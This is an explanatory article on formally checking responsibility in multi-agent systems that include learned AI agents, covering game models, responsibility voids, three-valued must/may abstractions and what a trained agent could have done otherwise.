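# Building sound game models of learned AI agents to verify responsibility

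## What does a responsibility check verify, and what model does it need?

A responsibility check is a formal test of a multi-agent system, one where several agents (programs, robots, people or a mix) jointly determine what happens. Before the system runs, an engineer writes a finite mathematical model of it and marks some outcomes as harmful. A program then searches the model for a harmful outcome that no agent could have prevented. If it finds none and the model is right, any harm that later occurs will be one that at least one agent could have prevented.

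Responsibility checking is a form of model checking, a branch of formal verification in which software tests whether a model of a system has a stated property. The idea of responsibility comes from philosophy. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt examined the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Computer scientists have since made "could have done otherwise" computable by defining it as having a strategy that avoids the harm no matter what the other agents do. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, trace this interpretation through more than a decade of work and call it counterfactual responsibility. This reading of responsibility is disputed. Frankfurt constructed cases against the principle, and Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, require a causal contribution and an alternative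 course of action, which is a weaker condition than control over the outcome. The discussion below still uses the counterfactual reading because it is the one the checks compute.

### The game behind the check

The usual model is a concurrent game structure, as defined in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002). It has a finite set of agents and a finite set of states. In each state, every agent has a non-empty list of available actions. All agents choose at the same moment, and a transition function maps the current state and their joint choice to exactly one next state. Each state is labelled with the facts that hold in it. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which each state leads to the next by some joint choice. The definition also covers systems in which agents take turns, because an agent can be given just one action in states where it is not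 its turn.

In an invented example, three purchasing agents, A, B and C, share a budget that covers one order. A and B can each order or hold. C can order, hold, or cancel all orders. The three overspend when at least two of them order and C does not cancel. The model has a start state and two end states, "within budget" and "overspent", and it stays in whichever end state it reaches. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint choices, and four of them lead to overspending.

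| | C orders | C holds | C cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both order | overspent | overspent | within budget |
| Only A orders | overspent | within budget | within budget |
| Only B orders | overspent | within budget | within budget |
| A and B both hold | overspent: no | within budget | within budget |

When A and B both hold, C's single order fits the budget, so the bottom row is safe throughout.

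A strategy fixes an agent's action after every possible history of the game. In a one-round game like this one, it is a single action. A coalition is any set of one or more agents, up to all of them, and its joint plan gives each member a strategy. The coalition can prevent an outcome if it has a joint plan under which no run contains the outcome, whatever the other agents do.

This test is demanding. If A holds, B and C can still both order, so A was not able to prevent the overspending, and the same goes for B. Even C cannot rely on holding, because A and B may both order. Cancelling is the only action in the table that prevents overspending whatever the other agents do.

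### Forward and backward responsibility

An agent has little real power if it has a winning action but cannot tell which action that is. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with drawing straws in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025). Alice hides a long and a short straw in her hand, and Bob picks left or right. One of his two choices always wins, but it would be strange to hold him responsible for missing it.

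Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, therefore add knowledge to the game. For each agent they specify which states the agent cannot tell apart, and they require the agent to have the same actions in all of them. They then count only uniform strategies, which pick the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. With S as the set of harmful states, they define two kinds of responsibility for a group:

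- A group is **forward responsible** for S in a state if it has a uniform strategy from that state that keeps every resulting run out of S, and no smaller group inside it has one.
- A group is **backward responsible** for S, given a history that ended in S, if it had such a strategy at some state along that history, and it is again minimal.

Forward responsibility is used in planning, such as deciding whether a team can carry out a task assigned to it, while backward responsibility is used to investigate an outcome afterward. The minimality condition excludes groups with unnecessary members. Without it, every group that contains C would be responsible for the budget, including the whole company. With it, two groups are forward responsible at the start: C alone, and A and B together, who can both hold and leave C with at most one order to place. A and C together do not qualify, since A adds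 nothing to what C can do.

The paper proves that a group is backward responsible given a history if and only if it is forward responsible in one of the states on that history. A program can therefore check a design in advance, without waiting for a history. It can work out which agents could still prevent the harm in each state, then look for a harmful run that never passes through a state where any agent could prevent it.

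The theorem depends on how one reads "minimal". Suppose C loses the cancel action and the agents move in the order A, B, C, each seeing the earlier choices. A orders, B holds, and C orders. At the start, A and C could have prevented the overspending together, but neither could have alone. After B held, C could have prevented it alone. If minimality applies across the whole history, C's later power disqualifies the pair. The theorem then fails, because the pair was forward responsible at the start. If minimality applies at each state separately, both the pair and C qualify, and the theorem holds. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' logical formula uses the second reading. The two readings agree for single agents, because the only smaller group is the empty one, which could not have prevented harm that occurred.

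In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) prove a different link between forward and backward responsibility, for games in which players never forget what they knew and did. A group is forward responsible from the start exactly when it contains a backward responsible group for every harmful run and none of its proper subsets does. So an agent such as C, which would be backward responsible whenever harm occurred, must have a plan at the outset that rules the harm out.

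### Harm that no single agent could have prevented

A responsibility void occurs when the harmful outcome happens and no single agent could have prevented it. A system is void-free if no possible run contains a void. Many authors call a void a "responsibility gap", but Naumov and Tao point out that this phrase is also used for harm done by something that lacks moral agency, such as a small child or an AI system. The check covers only the first meaning, which concerns who had power over the outcome.

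The purchasing system is void-free because C could have cancelled in each of its four harmful outcomes. This doesn't guarantee that C ever will cancel, so a void-free system can still overspend every day.

Without the cancel action, eight joint choices remain, and the same four overspend. If one agent holds, the other two can still both order, so no single agent could have prevented any of the four, and all four are voids. Any two agents could have prevented them by both holding, so the two are responsible as a group even though neither is responsible alone. A group's plan fixes both choices at once, whereas an agent acting alone has to allow for the worst that everyone else might do, including its partner.

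Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe a more complex case. Four community leaders visit a king. Two carry poison (1 gram and 3 grams) and two carry an antidote (3 grams and 5 grams). Each gram of one neutralises a gram of the other, and a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. All four drop their pills into the king's wine, and he dies of too much antidote. No leader could have ensured his survival alone. The holder of the 5-gram pill could have done so together with any one of the others, and so could the other three together. To divide the blame, the paper uses the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that averages how much each member adds to the possible groups. The holder of the 5-gram pill gets one half and the others get one sixth each. Applied to the purchasing agents without the cancel action, the same formula gives each a third. These shares divide a group's responsibility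 without giving any agent a power it lacked, so the void remains.

Making agents act in turn can remove some voids. In the version without cancelling, the sequence A, B, C removes two of the four, since C can see that one order has already been placed and hold back. The other two remain because C can do nothing useful once A and B have both ordered. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, find the same limit in clemency for prisoners on death row, where a state board and the governor must both agree. A void remains whichever of them decides first. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could never have guaranteed clemency by itself.

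The verdict also depends on which outcome the engineer calls harmful. Naumov and Tao consider the rule for launching American Minuteman missiles, under which the President authorises a launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. Any of the three could have prevented a launch, but if the harm is a failure to retaliate, none of them could have prevented it, because no one person can guarantee a launch. They also show that, when agents have perfect information, a yes-or-no procedure has a responsible agent for *every* outcome only if each path through it gives some agent the power to force either answer. The purchasing check does not have to meet this condition if only overspending counts as harm, because C can prevent overspending, even though C cannot cause it alone.

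Mohsen and Naumov propose a stricter requirement, peer *k*-oversight, as protection against unreliable or rogue AI agents. It requires at least *k* agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome. The purchasing system meets this requirement only for *k* = 1. If C malfunctions, neither A nor B can protect the budget alone.

Even with a complete model, the check can require a lot of computation. It has three layers: for every harmful joint choice, there must be an agent with an action that prevents the harm for every choice the others might still make. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a logical formula describes the system and each agent acts once in a fixed order, this problem is complete for Π₃, a complexity class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Writing the system out as a table makes the search easier, but the table can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

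### What a learned agent leaves open

Whoever modeled the leaders, boards and missile officers also listed what they could do. An engineer can't copy such a list from a learned agent. Its choices come from a trained neural network, which turns an input into an output, and the network's weights contain no table of states and actions.

Most current examples are language models that call tools, and these have a second part, the harness. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the agent as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The exact boundary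 of the harness is still unsettled. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors separate a "scaffold" assembled beforehand, such as the system prompt and tool definitions, from the harness that runs it. The paper rejects this split because the harness keeps reassembling and extending the scaffold's contents during the run.

Engineers can read a harness to see that C has a cancel tool and what happens to the database when C uses it. But these descriptions leave three inputs to the definition of a game structure uncertain. This is an inference from combining the two bodies of work.

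The first is the agent's actions. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines which tools the model may call, but a list of tools doesn't reliably show which actions the agent can take. C may have a cancel tool that its network never selects on any input, or it may have no cancel tool but still be able to email the supplier to cancel. Whether C can cancel determines whether the purchasing system has no voids or four. Some models therefore separate must actions, which an agent certainly has, from may actions, which it might have.

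The second is knowledge. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes the harness as determining what the model sees and how the state of a task persists. The harness therefore sets an upper limit on C's information at each step, but the network may not use all of that information, such as a line deep in a long prompt. C's knowledge doesn't matter in the purchasing example, because cancelling works whatever A and B have done. If C had to cancel one particular order, its power would depend on knowing which one.

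The third is joint behaviour, which is the easiest to overlook. The test already allows for the worst that the other agents can do together, so a secret pact between A and B cannot take away C's power to cancel, as long as the pact uses only actions in the model. But the model also assumes that A and B decide separately. If they agree on their orders together, an engineer might reasonably treat them as one agent. The version without cancelling then has no voids, because that agent could have held both orders. Mohsen and Naumov deliberately produce this effect in an example where putting two of three polluting factories under one company removes the void.

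Even a complete record of the agents' possible runs does not determine who was able to prevent what. Alur and colleagues describe two games in which a process sets a variable *x* and its environment sets a variable *y*. In the first, the environment chooses *y* independently of the process's latest move. In the second, it can make *y* depend on the new value of *x* within the same step. Both games allow exactly the same runs, but only the second gives the environment a strategy that keeps *x* and *y* equal at all times.

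## When does a verdict on a simplified model hold for the real system?

Every finite model of a learned agent leaves something out. The real purchasing system can start with different suppliers, prices, times of day and prompts, but the engineer has merged all of these into one start state in the model. Merging states is the basic operation of abstraction. The engineer groups the real states, usually by whether they agree on the facts that matter to the check, and represents each group with one model state.

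Merging discards detail, so applying a verdict on the merged model to the real system requires an argument. The abstraction is sound if every definite verdict on the model also holds for the system. A sound model can still be crude and leave questions open.

### Why extra behaviour is safe for accidents but not for responsibility

The most common kind of property, such as that the system never overspends, is easy to verify with a model that contains every run of the real system and perhaps some runs that cannot really happen. Such a model is called an over-approximation. Merging states into groups produces one if the model allows a step from one group to another whenever any real state in the first has a step to any real state in the second. If no run of the model overspends, no real run does. But a run that overspends in the model may be impossible in the real system, so the engineer has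 to look more closely.

The recipe fails for "C could have prevented it", because that claim is about what C can do against everything A and B can do. Extra actions for A and B make the claim harder to satisfy, but extra actions for C make it easier. A list that gives all three agents extra actions can therefore make the claim true in the model when it is false in the real system.

In the purchasing model, C's cancel action covers all four harmful outcomes, so the check returns "void-free". Suppose A also has an unlisted action, paying the supplier directly, that overspends the budget whatever B and C do. A then has three actions, B two and C three, which gives 18 joint choices. The six that include a direct payment all overspend, raising the number of harmful outcomes from four to ten.

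All ten harmful outcomes in the real system are voids, meaning that no agent is responsible for them, even though the check on the model found a responsible agent for every harmful outcome. C can no longer guarantee anything by cancelling, because A might pay directly, and B cannot either, for the same reason. A can refrain from paying, but B and C could still both order.

The four original outcomes became voids even though nobody pays directly in any of them. When A and B order and C holds, C could have saved the budget by cancelling. But C needs a strategy that works whatever the others do, and it has none, because A could have paid directly. An engineer could therefore watch thousands of runs without seeing a direct payment and still have the wrong verdict on every harmful run.

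A is not responsible even when it pays directly and causes the overspending by itself, because holding would have left B and C free to overspend. Readers who find this perverse have a reason to prefer Braham and van Hees's causal condition.

Omitting an action can also cause the opposite error. If C can cancel but the engineer leaves that action out, the model has eight joint choices, four harmful outcomes and four voids, while the real system has no voids. This false alarm is less dangerous than a missed void, but it may lead a company to redesign a system that was fine.

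Listing every conceivable action does not help either, because the check would then treat cancelling as available to C, even though C's network may never select it.

### Comparing abilities instead of runs

Verification researchers use simulation relations to compare two models step by step. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca, 2014) describes both the ordinary kind and the kind that games need. In the paper's games, Player 1 picks an action, and Player 2 then picks one of the results the action allows. For the purchasing system, Player 1 can be C, and Player 2 can be A and B acting together.

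Both relations pair states of a game G with states of a game H that carry the same labels. They differ in what must hold at the next step:

- In a simulation from G to H, for every action *a* in G and every result *t* of *a*, there is an action *a′* in H with a result *t′* that pairs with *t*.
- In an alternating simulation from G to H, for every action *a* in G there is an action *a′* in H such that every result *t′* of *a′* pairs with some result *t* of *a*.

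Alternating simulation is named for its alternation of "for every" and "there is". For each action in G, Player 1 in H needs one reply that works for every result Player 2 might pick. Alternating simulation carries statements of the form "Player 1 has a strategy for this" from G to H, as simulation does for statements of the form "some run does this".

An attempt to build an alternating simulation from the original purchasing model to the system with direct payment fails at C's cancel action. Cancelling leads only to "within budget" in the model, but in the real system every action of C, including cancelling, can end in "overspent" because A may pay. No action available to C in the real system matches the model's cancel action, so C's ability does not carry over.

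If the model's only fault is a missing cancel action, an alternating simulation from model to system exists, since C can hold or order in the system wherever it does so in the model. Every ability in the model therefore carries over to the real system. To carry over "C cannot prevent this" as well, the engineer would need an alternating simulation from system to model, but the model has no counterpart to C's real cancel action.

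Void-freedom is a claim about both runs and strategies, because it requires every harmful run to pass through a state where some agent has a strategy to prevent the harm. It follows from the definitions that the engineer has to carry runs from the system to the model and strategies from the model to the system. Chatterjee and colleagues define a combined simulation that imposes both step conditions at once, and give a quadratic-time algorithm to compute it. However, this relation carries runs and strategies in the same direction. It suits a claim such as "some run exists on which C stays able to cancel", but it is not enough for a void-free verdict.

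### Must actions, may actions and a third truth value

Testing for a simulation assumes that someone has written out both games. Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, instead build the caution into the model. Their three-valued game structure has two action lists, must and may, with every must action also on the may list. It has two sets of transitions as well, and merging determines them:

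- The model has a **may transition** from one merged state to another, under a given joint choice, if at least one real state in the first leads to a real state in the second.
- It has a **must transition** if every real state in the first does.

A fact such as "overspent" is true of a merged state if it holds in all the real states inside it, false if it holds in none of them, and undefined if it holds in only some.

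The paper states its properties in Strategy Logic, which can express "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". The claim that an agent has a strategy for some goal is true if a strategy consisting of must actions succeeds, false if every strategy consisting of may actions fails, and undefined otherwise. The claim that every strategy achieves the goal is true if all strategies consisting of may actions succeed and false if some strategy consisting of must actions fails. A strategy succeeds if the goal holds on every run along may transitions, and fails if at least one run along must transitions violates the goal.

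The paper's preservation theorem guarantees that any formula that is true or false in the merged model has the same value in the original. If a formula is undefined in the merged model, the theorem doesn't determine its value in the original. If the two lists coincide, each joint choice has a single result, and no fact is undefined, then every formula is either true or false and the definitions reduce to the ordinary ones.

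Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) give a good reason for using a third truth value in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*. A property can be true or false of the world while the model is only partly conclusive. In their example, a monitor checks whether a reactor will ever be cooled down, and no finite record can settle the question until the cooling happens. They also show that must and may models are a special case of a more general scheme, in which the computation needed for verification grows only linearly with the number of truth values.

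Not every three-valued definition suits responsibility. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2015), the claim that an agent can achieve a goal is false only if the other agents have a strategy that defeats it. In one example, two agents each pick one of two actions, and a fact *q* holds in the next state if the picks match. Agent 1 cannot guarantee a match, but agent 2 cannot guarantee a mismatch either, so the claim that agent 1 can achieve *q* is undefined, even though the model is complete. A void check needs this claim to be false, because agent 1 could not secure the outcome. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn chose their definitions for speed, and they say that their ability operator does not in general express enforcement.

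### A rule for voids

In Strategy Logic, "C can prevent overspending" reads: there is a strategy for C such that, for every strategy of A and every strategy of B, the system never overspends. Under the three-valued definitions, "there is" limits C to must actions, and "for every" gives A and B all their may actions. The claim also has to hold along all may transitions. This yields a rule for crediting an agent with prevention: *allow that agent only its must actions, and allow everyone else may actions and may transitions.*

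Belardinelli and colleagues do not discuss responsibility, so applying the definitions to it is an inference. They also give all agents the same action set in every state, because Strategy Logic lets different agents use the same strategy. The purchasing agents need separate lists. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) provides must and may actions for each agent in each state. A claim that a coalition can achieve something is true only if its members can do so using only must actions, while outsiders can use may actions and the model follows may transitions. This is the rule above, stated for coalitions and without mentioning voids.

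To turn it into a void check, call a model state *covered* if the rule credits at least one agent with prevention there. The check returns "void-free" if every run along may transitions that reaches possible harm, meaning a state where "harmful" is true or undefined, first passes through a covered state. Assume for now that every agent sees the whole state. The verdict then transfers to the real system, by the following argument, which also goes beyond the two papers:

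1. Take any real run that reaches harm, and replace each real state with the merged state that contains it. Every real action is on the may list and every real step follows a may transition, so the result is a run of the model. It reaches possible harm, because its last state contains a harmful real state.
2. Since the verdict was "void-free", this model run first passes through a covered state. Some agent, say C, has a strategy there that consists of must actions and keeps "harmful" false, whatever may actions the others take.
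3. C can follow that strategy in the real system by checking which merged states the run has passed through. C really has each action the strategy requires, because all of them are must actions.
4. Whatever A and B really do from then on, the real run still corresponds to a model run on which "harmful" stays false. No real state along it is harmful.
5. C was therefore able to prevent the harm in the original run, so that run was not a void.

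The argument requires three conditions. The may side of the model must include everything the agents can do and every effect their actions can have. The must lists can include only what an agent can do. A model state can be marked "not harmful" only if none of the real states inside it is harmful. The lists can come from merging the states of a fully known system, as in both papers, or from studying a trained network, so the method can be useful for learned agents, for which nobody has the full system written down. The guarantee depends on the two lists meeting these conditions, and estimating the lists is a separate problem.

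To confirm that a void exists, the engineer swaps the roles of may and must. The model has to contain a run to certain harm that uses only must actions and must transitions. In every state along that run, each agent has to fail even when it can use all its may actions and the others can use only their must actions. If the model passes neither test, the verdict is undefined.

For the purchasing system, the result depends on how sure the engineer is about two actions. An action is "certain" if it is on the must list and "possible" if it is only on the may list.

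| C's cancel action | A's direct payment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| certain | ruled out | void-free |
| certain | possible | undefined |
| possible | ruled out | undefined |
| ruled out | ruled out | voids (4) |
| certain | certain | voids (10) |
| possible | certain | voids (8 or 10) |

The last row shows that the engineer does not have to resolve every doubt. Once it is certain that A can pay directly, the system has voids whether or not C can cancel, so investigating C's cancel tool would only change the number of voids.

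Engineers can run such tests with an existing model checker, MCMAS. Belardinelli and colleagues split each three-valued model into two ordinary ones and check both with it. In the first, agents whose strategies the formula introduces with "there is" use must actions, and the others use may actions. If the formula holds in this model, it also holds in the three-valued one. In the second, the two groups swap action types, and a failure there disproves the formula. To check for voids, an engineer would need a pair of models for each agent who might have prevented the harm.

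### When the verdict is undefined

An undefined verdict often means the engineer has merged states that should be separate. Suppose the supplier accepts cancellations by day but ignores them at night, and the model has one start state for both. If A and B order and C cancels, the real system stays within budget by day and overspends at night. The merged state has may transitions to both end states but no must transition to either. Cancelling therefore no longer counts as prevention by C, but it doesn't certainly fail either, so the verdict is undefined.

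The engineer can fix this through refinement, splitting the merged state into day and night states and running the check again. By day, C can prevent all four harmful outcomes. At night, there is a fifth harmful outcome because cancelling no longer helps when A and B both order, and all five are voids. If the company runs the purchasing system only in office hours, the engineer can drop the night state, and the verdict becomes "void-free".

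In a large model, the state to split is less obvious. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the "CEGAR" in the title of the paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, uses the failed check to choose it. The refinement framework of Belardinelli and colleagues similarly traces an undefined formula back to a "failure state" where the uncertainty begins.

The paper's running example has two trains and a controller at a junction. The question is whether one train and the controller can settle on the left-hand track and then get the train across before the system returns to its start. Merging reduces the eight states to five, but one merged state combines two states in which the pair has chosen left with two in which it has chosen right. "Chosen left" is therefore undefined in that state, which makes the answer to the whole question undefined too. The procedure finds this state, splits it according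 to the track chosen, and runs the check again. The result is then "true".

Splitting states cannot settle every verdict. With imperfect information and agents that remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can decide every question about what a coalition can achieve. The procedure always stops, but sometimes its result is "undefined". Splitting also can't remove uncertainty that merging didn't cause. If the engineer doesn't know whether A can pay directly, splitting the start state won't resolve that. Only better evidence about A, or a change to the harness that blocks the payment, will settle the verdict.

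### How much merging can save

Belardinelli and colleagues tested state merging on a scheduler in which several processes compete for a processor and an arbiter admits one at a time. They merged all states in which at least one process was waiting, a choice they assume an expert on the system would make. With nine processes, this reduced the model from 2,817 states and about 5.9 million transitions to 12 states and 123 may transitions, 114 of which were also must transitions. Building the small model took 18 minutes and checking it took about half a minute. Without merging, MCMAS took about an hour for three processes and hit the three-hour limit with four.

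These figures are encouraging about model size but are weaker evidence about responsibility. The timing experiment checked that two processes never hold the processor at once, whatever strategies the agents use. An ordinary over-approximation would have been enough for this kind of "nothing bad happens" property. The paper also reports a test of 10,000 randomly generated formulas on the same abstraction, in which 83% received a definite value. Void checks are not random formulas, so their rate of definite answers could be much higher or lower.

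The experiment also built the merged model from the complete one. With ten processes, the complete model no longer fitted into memory, so the tool could not build the merged model either. Engineers who work with learned agents have no complete model to start from, so they will have to build the merged model directly.

### What an agent cannot see

Step 3 of the argument above assumed that C could look up which merged states the run had passed through. With imperfect information, C may be unable to do this. Suppose the supplier has one cancellation form for the day and another for the night, and C has no clock. In a model that keeps day and night apart, C has a winning strategy, which is to use the right form for the time. The real C cannot follow this strategy because it cannot tell which form is right, so the model gives C a power that C lacks.

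Belardinelli and colleagues avoid this error by merging all the states that a coalition cannot reliably tell apart. For a single agent, these are the states that look the same to it. Day and night become one state in which either form may fail, so C gets no credit for prevention. Any strategy that survives this merging is automatically uniform. However, the merging leaves more verdicts undefined, and each abstraction works for only one coalition. Since a void check tests A, B and C separately, it would need an abstraction for each and a way to combine the results, which Belardinelli and colleagues leave to future work. The engineer also has to know what each agent can tell apart, which is hard to determine for a neural network.

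An alternative is to prove that the simple model and the detailed one give an agent exactly the same abilities. Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, do this for ThreeBallot, a voting protocol that uses no cryptography. They wanted to know whether an attacker has a strategy for finding out how someone voted. Their tool is a bisimulation, a relation between two models that works in both directions. For a group of agents, it has to meet four conditions:

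- Paired states carry the same labels.
- If a group member cannot tell two states apart in one model, the other model has a matching pair.
- Strategies translate in whole blocks. A block contains all the states that chains of "some member cannot tell these two apart" connect, and a strategy on one block must have a counterpart that works across the entire matching block.
- No state pairs with states from two different blocks.

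The fourth condition corrects an earlier version of the work, whose preservation theorem was false without it. The counterexample has a single agent without memory. In the smaller model, the agent keeps returning to the same block, and to reach its goal it would have to play *a* on the first visit and *b* on the second. It cannot, because both visits look the same to it. The larger model has a separate copy of the block for each visit, and the agent can tell the copies apart, so it succeeds by playing *a* in the first and *b* in the second. The two models meet the first three conditions, even though the agent can reach its goal in only one of them. If an engineer made the same mistake in a responsibility model, for instance by numbering C's turns when C does not keep count of them, the check could wrongly find that C is able to prevent harm.

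Even when two models match in both events and knowledge, an agent can have different strategic abilities in each. Belardinelli and colleagues show this for an established bisimulation for logics of time and knowledge.

Deciding whether two models are bisimilar is NP-hard, so the ThreeBallot team proposed simpler models by intuition and proved them equivalent by hand, for the attacker only. The simpler models were not always faster to check. With two voters and three candidates, one simplification cut the model from about 330 million states to 11 million, but the check took 29 seconds instead of 13. With four candidates, the model checker MCMAS finished the original in about an hour and had not finished the simplified version after two. MCMAS stores states in a compressed form, which in the three-candidate case was slightly larger for the simplified model than for the original.

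MCMAS also crashed or gave inconsistent results in some tests with uniform strategies, so the team ran further tests as if the attacker saw everything. This was valid because the answers were negative, and an attacker who cannot succeed with full information cannot succeed with less. Likewise, if no agent could have prevented a harm even with full information, the void is real. But a verdict that fully informed agents leave no void may not hold when they have less information, because the agent who could have prevented the harm may not be able to see which action would do so.

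## What counts as something a trained agent could have done?

Under the rule for voids, an agent gets credit for preventing harm only if it can do so using actions it certainly has. It is hard to say what it means for a trained agent to have an action. Once an engineer fixes the network's weights, the prompt and the random seed (a number that determines how the software picks among the network's likely outputs), the agent takes exactly one action in each situation.

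Suppose an engineer models the purchasing agents A, B and C by recording what they do under fixed settings. The model then has one joint choice instead of twelve. If that choice overspends, it is a void, because no agent in the model has an alternative action. Varying the supplier's prices adds runs, but every run that overspends is still a void, so the check shows only whether the system overspends. To check responsibility, the engineer has to add actions that the agents did not take, and needs grounds for choosing them.

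### The same problem in the free-will debate

Philosophers face this puzzle about people in a deterministic world, where each complete state of the world allows only one future. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, separates three readings of "the agent can do otherwise":

- Conditional: if the agent tried to do otherwise, it would succeed.
- Dispositional: the agent has a disposition to do otherwise when it tries to in suitable circumstances.
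- Modal: doing otherwise is possible for the agent.

List argues that the conditional and dispositional readings are too permissive about what counts as an ability. Someone whose obsession prevents them from ever trying to act differently still passes the conditional test, because they would succeed if they tried. A pianist who generally plays a sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition still has the disposition to play it.

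Both cases have counterparts among language-model agents. C's network might never select the cancel tool on any input, although the tool would work if called. Or C might cancel reliably in short tests but never after reading fifty pages of supplier emails.

List defends the modal reading by describing the agent more coarsely than physics does. Many physical states fit the same description of an agent and its surroundings. These states can lead to different actions, so several actions are possible for the agent even though each physical state allows only one. The merged states of an abstraction work the same way. If C cancels at some prices and holds at others, and one model state covers all prices, both actions occur in that state.

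That is enough for a may list but not for a must list, because C does only one of the two things at any given price. Coarse description therefore supplies alternatives for agents that might cause harm, but not for the agent that is supposed to prevent it. Philosophers also dispute List's argument itself. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model from List's own assumptions and concludes that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agent's level. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles is sympathetic to the general idea that the kind of possibility determinism excludes is not the kind free will needs, but calls List's agent-level version questionable.

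### Four sources of alternatives

An engineer has to decide which alternatives go into the model, but can do so without settling the free-will debate. There are at least four candidates for what counts as an alternative. The comparison of them, including who would be responsible under each, is inferred from several separate literatures.

- Permission: every action the harness lets the agent take.
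- Probability: every action the trained policy takes with a probability above zero.
- Elicitation: every action that prompting or further training can bring out.
- Replacement: every action that a different agent in the same role could take.

Most responsibility games use the permission reading without comment, because the people who build them write the action lists themselves. In an example from *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026), two cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Mu and Najib divide the responsibility by comparing the certain crash with what would have happened if one or both cars had done their best to avoid it. A braking car can still fail to stop, so the crash probability would have been 0.2 if only the first had braked, 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.12 if both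 had. The Shapley value then gives the first car 0.64 and the second 0.24. The first car gets more because it was better able to stop.

Both cars' strategies assign zero probability to braking, so under the probability reading neither could have braked and both shares of responsibility are zero. The permission reading avoids this result, but an agent can then be blamed for not taking an action that its network would never select. In that case the verdict is about the agent's position, and the power to prevent the harm lay with whoever put the network in that position.

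The probability reading depends heavily on the sampling method. Harding and Sharadin explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a language model gives every token (a word or fragment of one) in its vocabulary a score, and separate software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The usual formula makes every probability greater than zero. If the software samples from all the tokens, C has some chance of producing any text that fits its output limit, including a command to cancel. If the software always picks the top-scoring token, C has only one action. Whoever chooses the sampling method would then decide what C is able to do, and so whether C can be responsible.

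A threshold makes this reading less arbitrary. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on reasoning in language models, separates tasks that a model has almost no chance of solving from tasks that it solves with at least a chosen probability δ, set high enough to exclude lucky guesses, and leaves a band between them. An engineer could similarly put actions above the higher threshold on the must list and all actions above the lower one on the may list. But the threshold has to apply to the whole strategy, because a strategy may need several actions in a row. If C takes each of five required actions with probability 0.9, independently, it completes the plan only 59% of the time.

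For the elicitation reading, Harding and Sharadin offer a definition close to List's conditional one, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They identify a language model with its trained function alone and treat the sampling method and the surrounding software, including any built-in prompt, as background conditions. Their definition covers general capabilities, such as being able to hit a home run, and not the ability to hit one on the next pitch. A responsibility check needs a claim about the more specific kind of ability, because it concerns whether C could have cancelled in this state, with this prompt.

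If C would have cancelled only under a better prompt, the alternative was available to the person who wrote the prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. An action that C learned through further training after the harm is weak evidence of what C could have done before it, though it may be evidence of what its developer could have done.

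### Comparing an agent with the best and worst in its role

The replacement reading has a worked-out method behind it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, model the situation as a Markov decision process, in which one agent chooses actions and the world responds with fixed probabilities. For a harmful event, a model checker computes three numbers in each state: the highest probability of harm that any allowed policy would produce (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the probability under the agent's actual policy (P_agent). Two measures follow:

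- scope of agency = P_max − P_min
- intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope measures how much the choice of policy matters. The quotient is 0 if the agent avoids the event as well as the best policy does, and 1 if it does as much as possible to bring the event about. For a whole trace, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to states with greater scope.

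The paper's case study is a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The original trace had a quotient of 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, too small to support a conclusion. The team therefore varied the slipperiness, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Across 21 traces in total, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the average scope to 0.50, which met the thresholds for evidence of intentional behaviour. The team then compared three cars, which had quotients of 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), the first would hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second ignored the pedestrian and the third drove cautiously. The result for the second, reckless car was still inconclusive after 100 traces.

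The method, applied to C, shows how influencing an outcome differs from being able to prevent it. Suppose A and B each order half the time, independently. The probability of overspending is 0 if C cancels, 1/4 if it holds and 3/4 if it orders. The scope is 3/4, and a C that always holds has a quotient of 1/3. Without the cancel action, the scope is still 1/2, and holding gives a quotient of 0, the best possible. Yet under the void check, this C could not have prevented overspending, because A and B might both order, however unlikely that is. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment and say that they do not explore responsibility voids.

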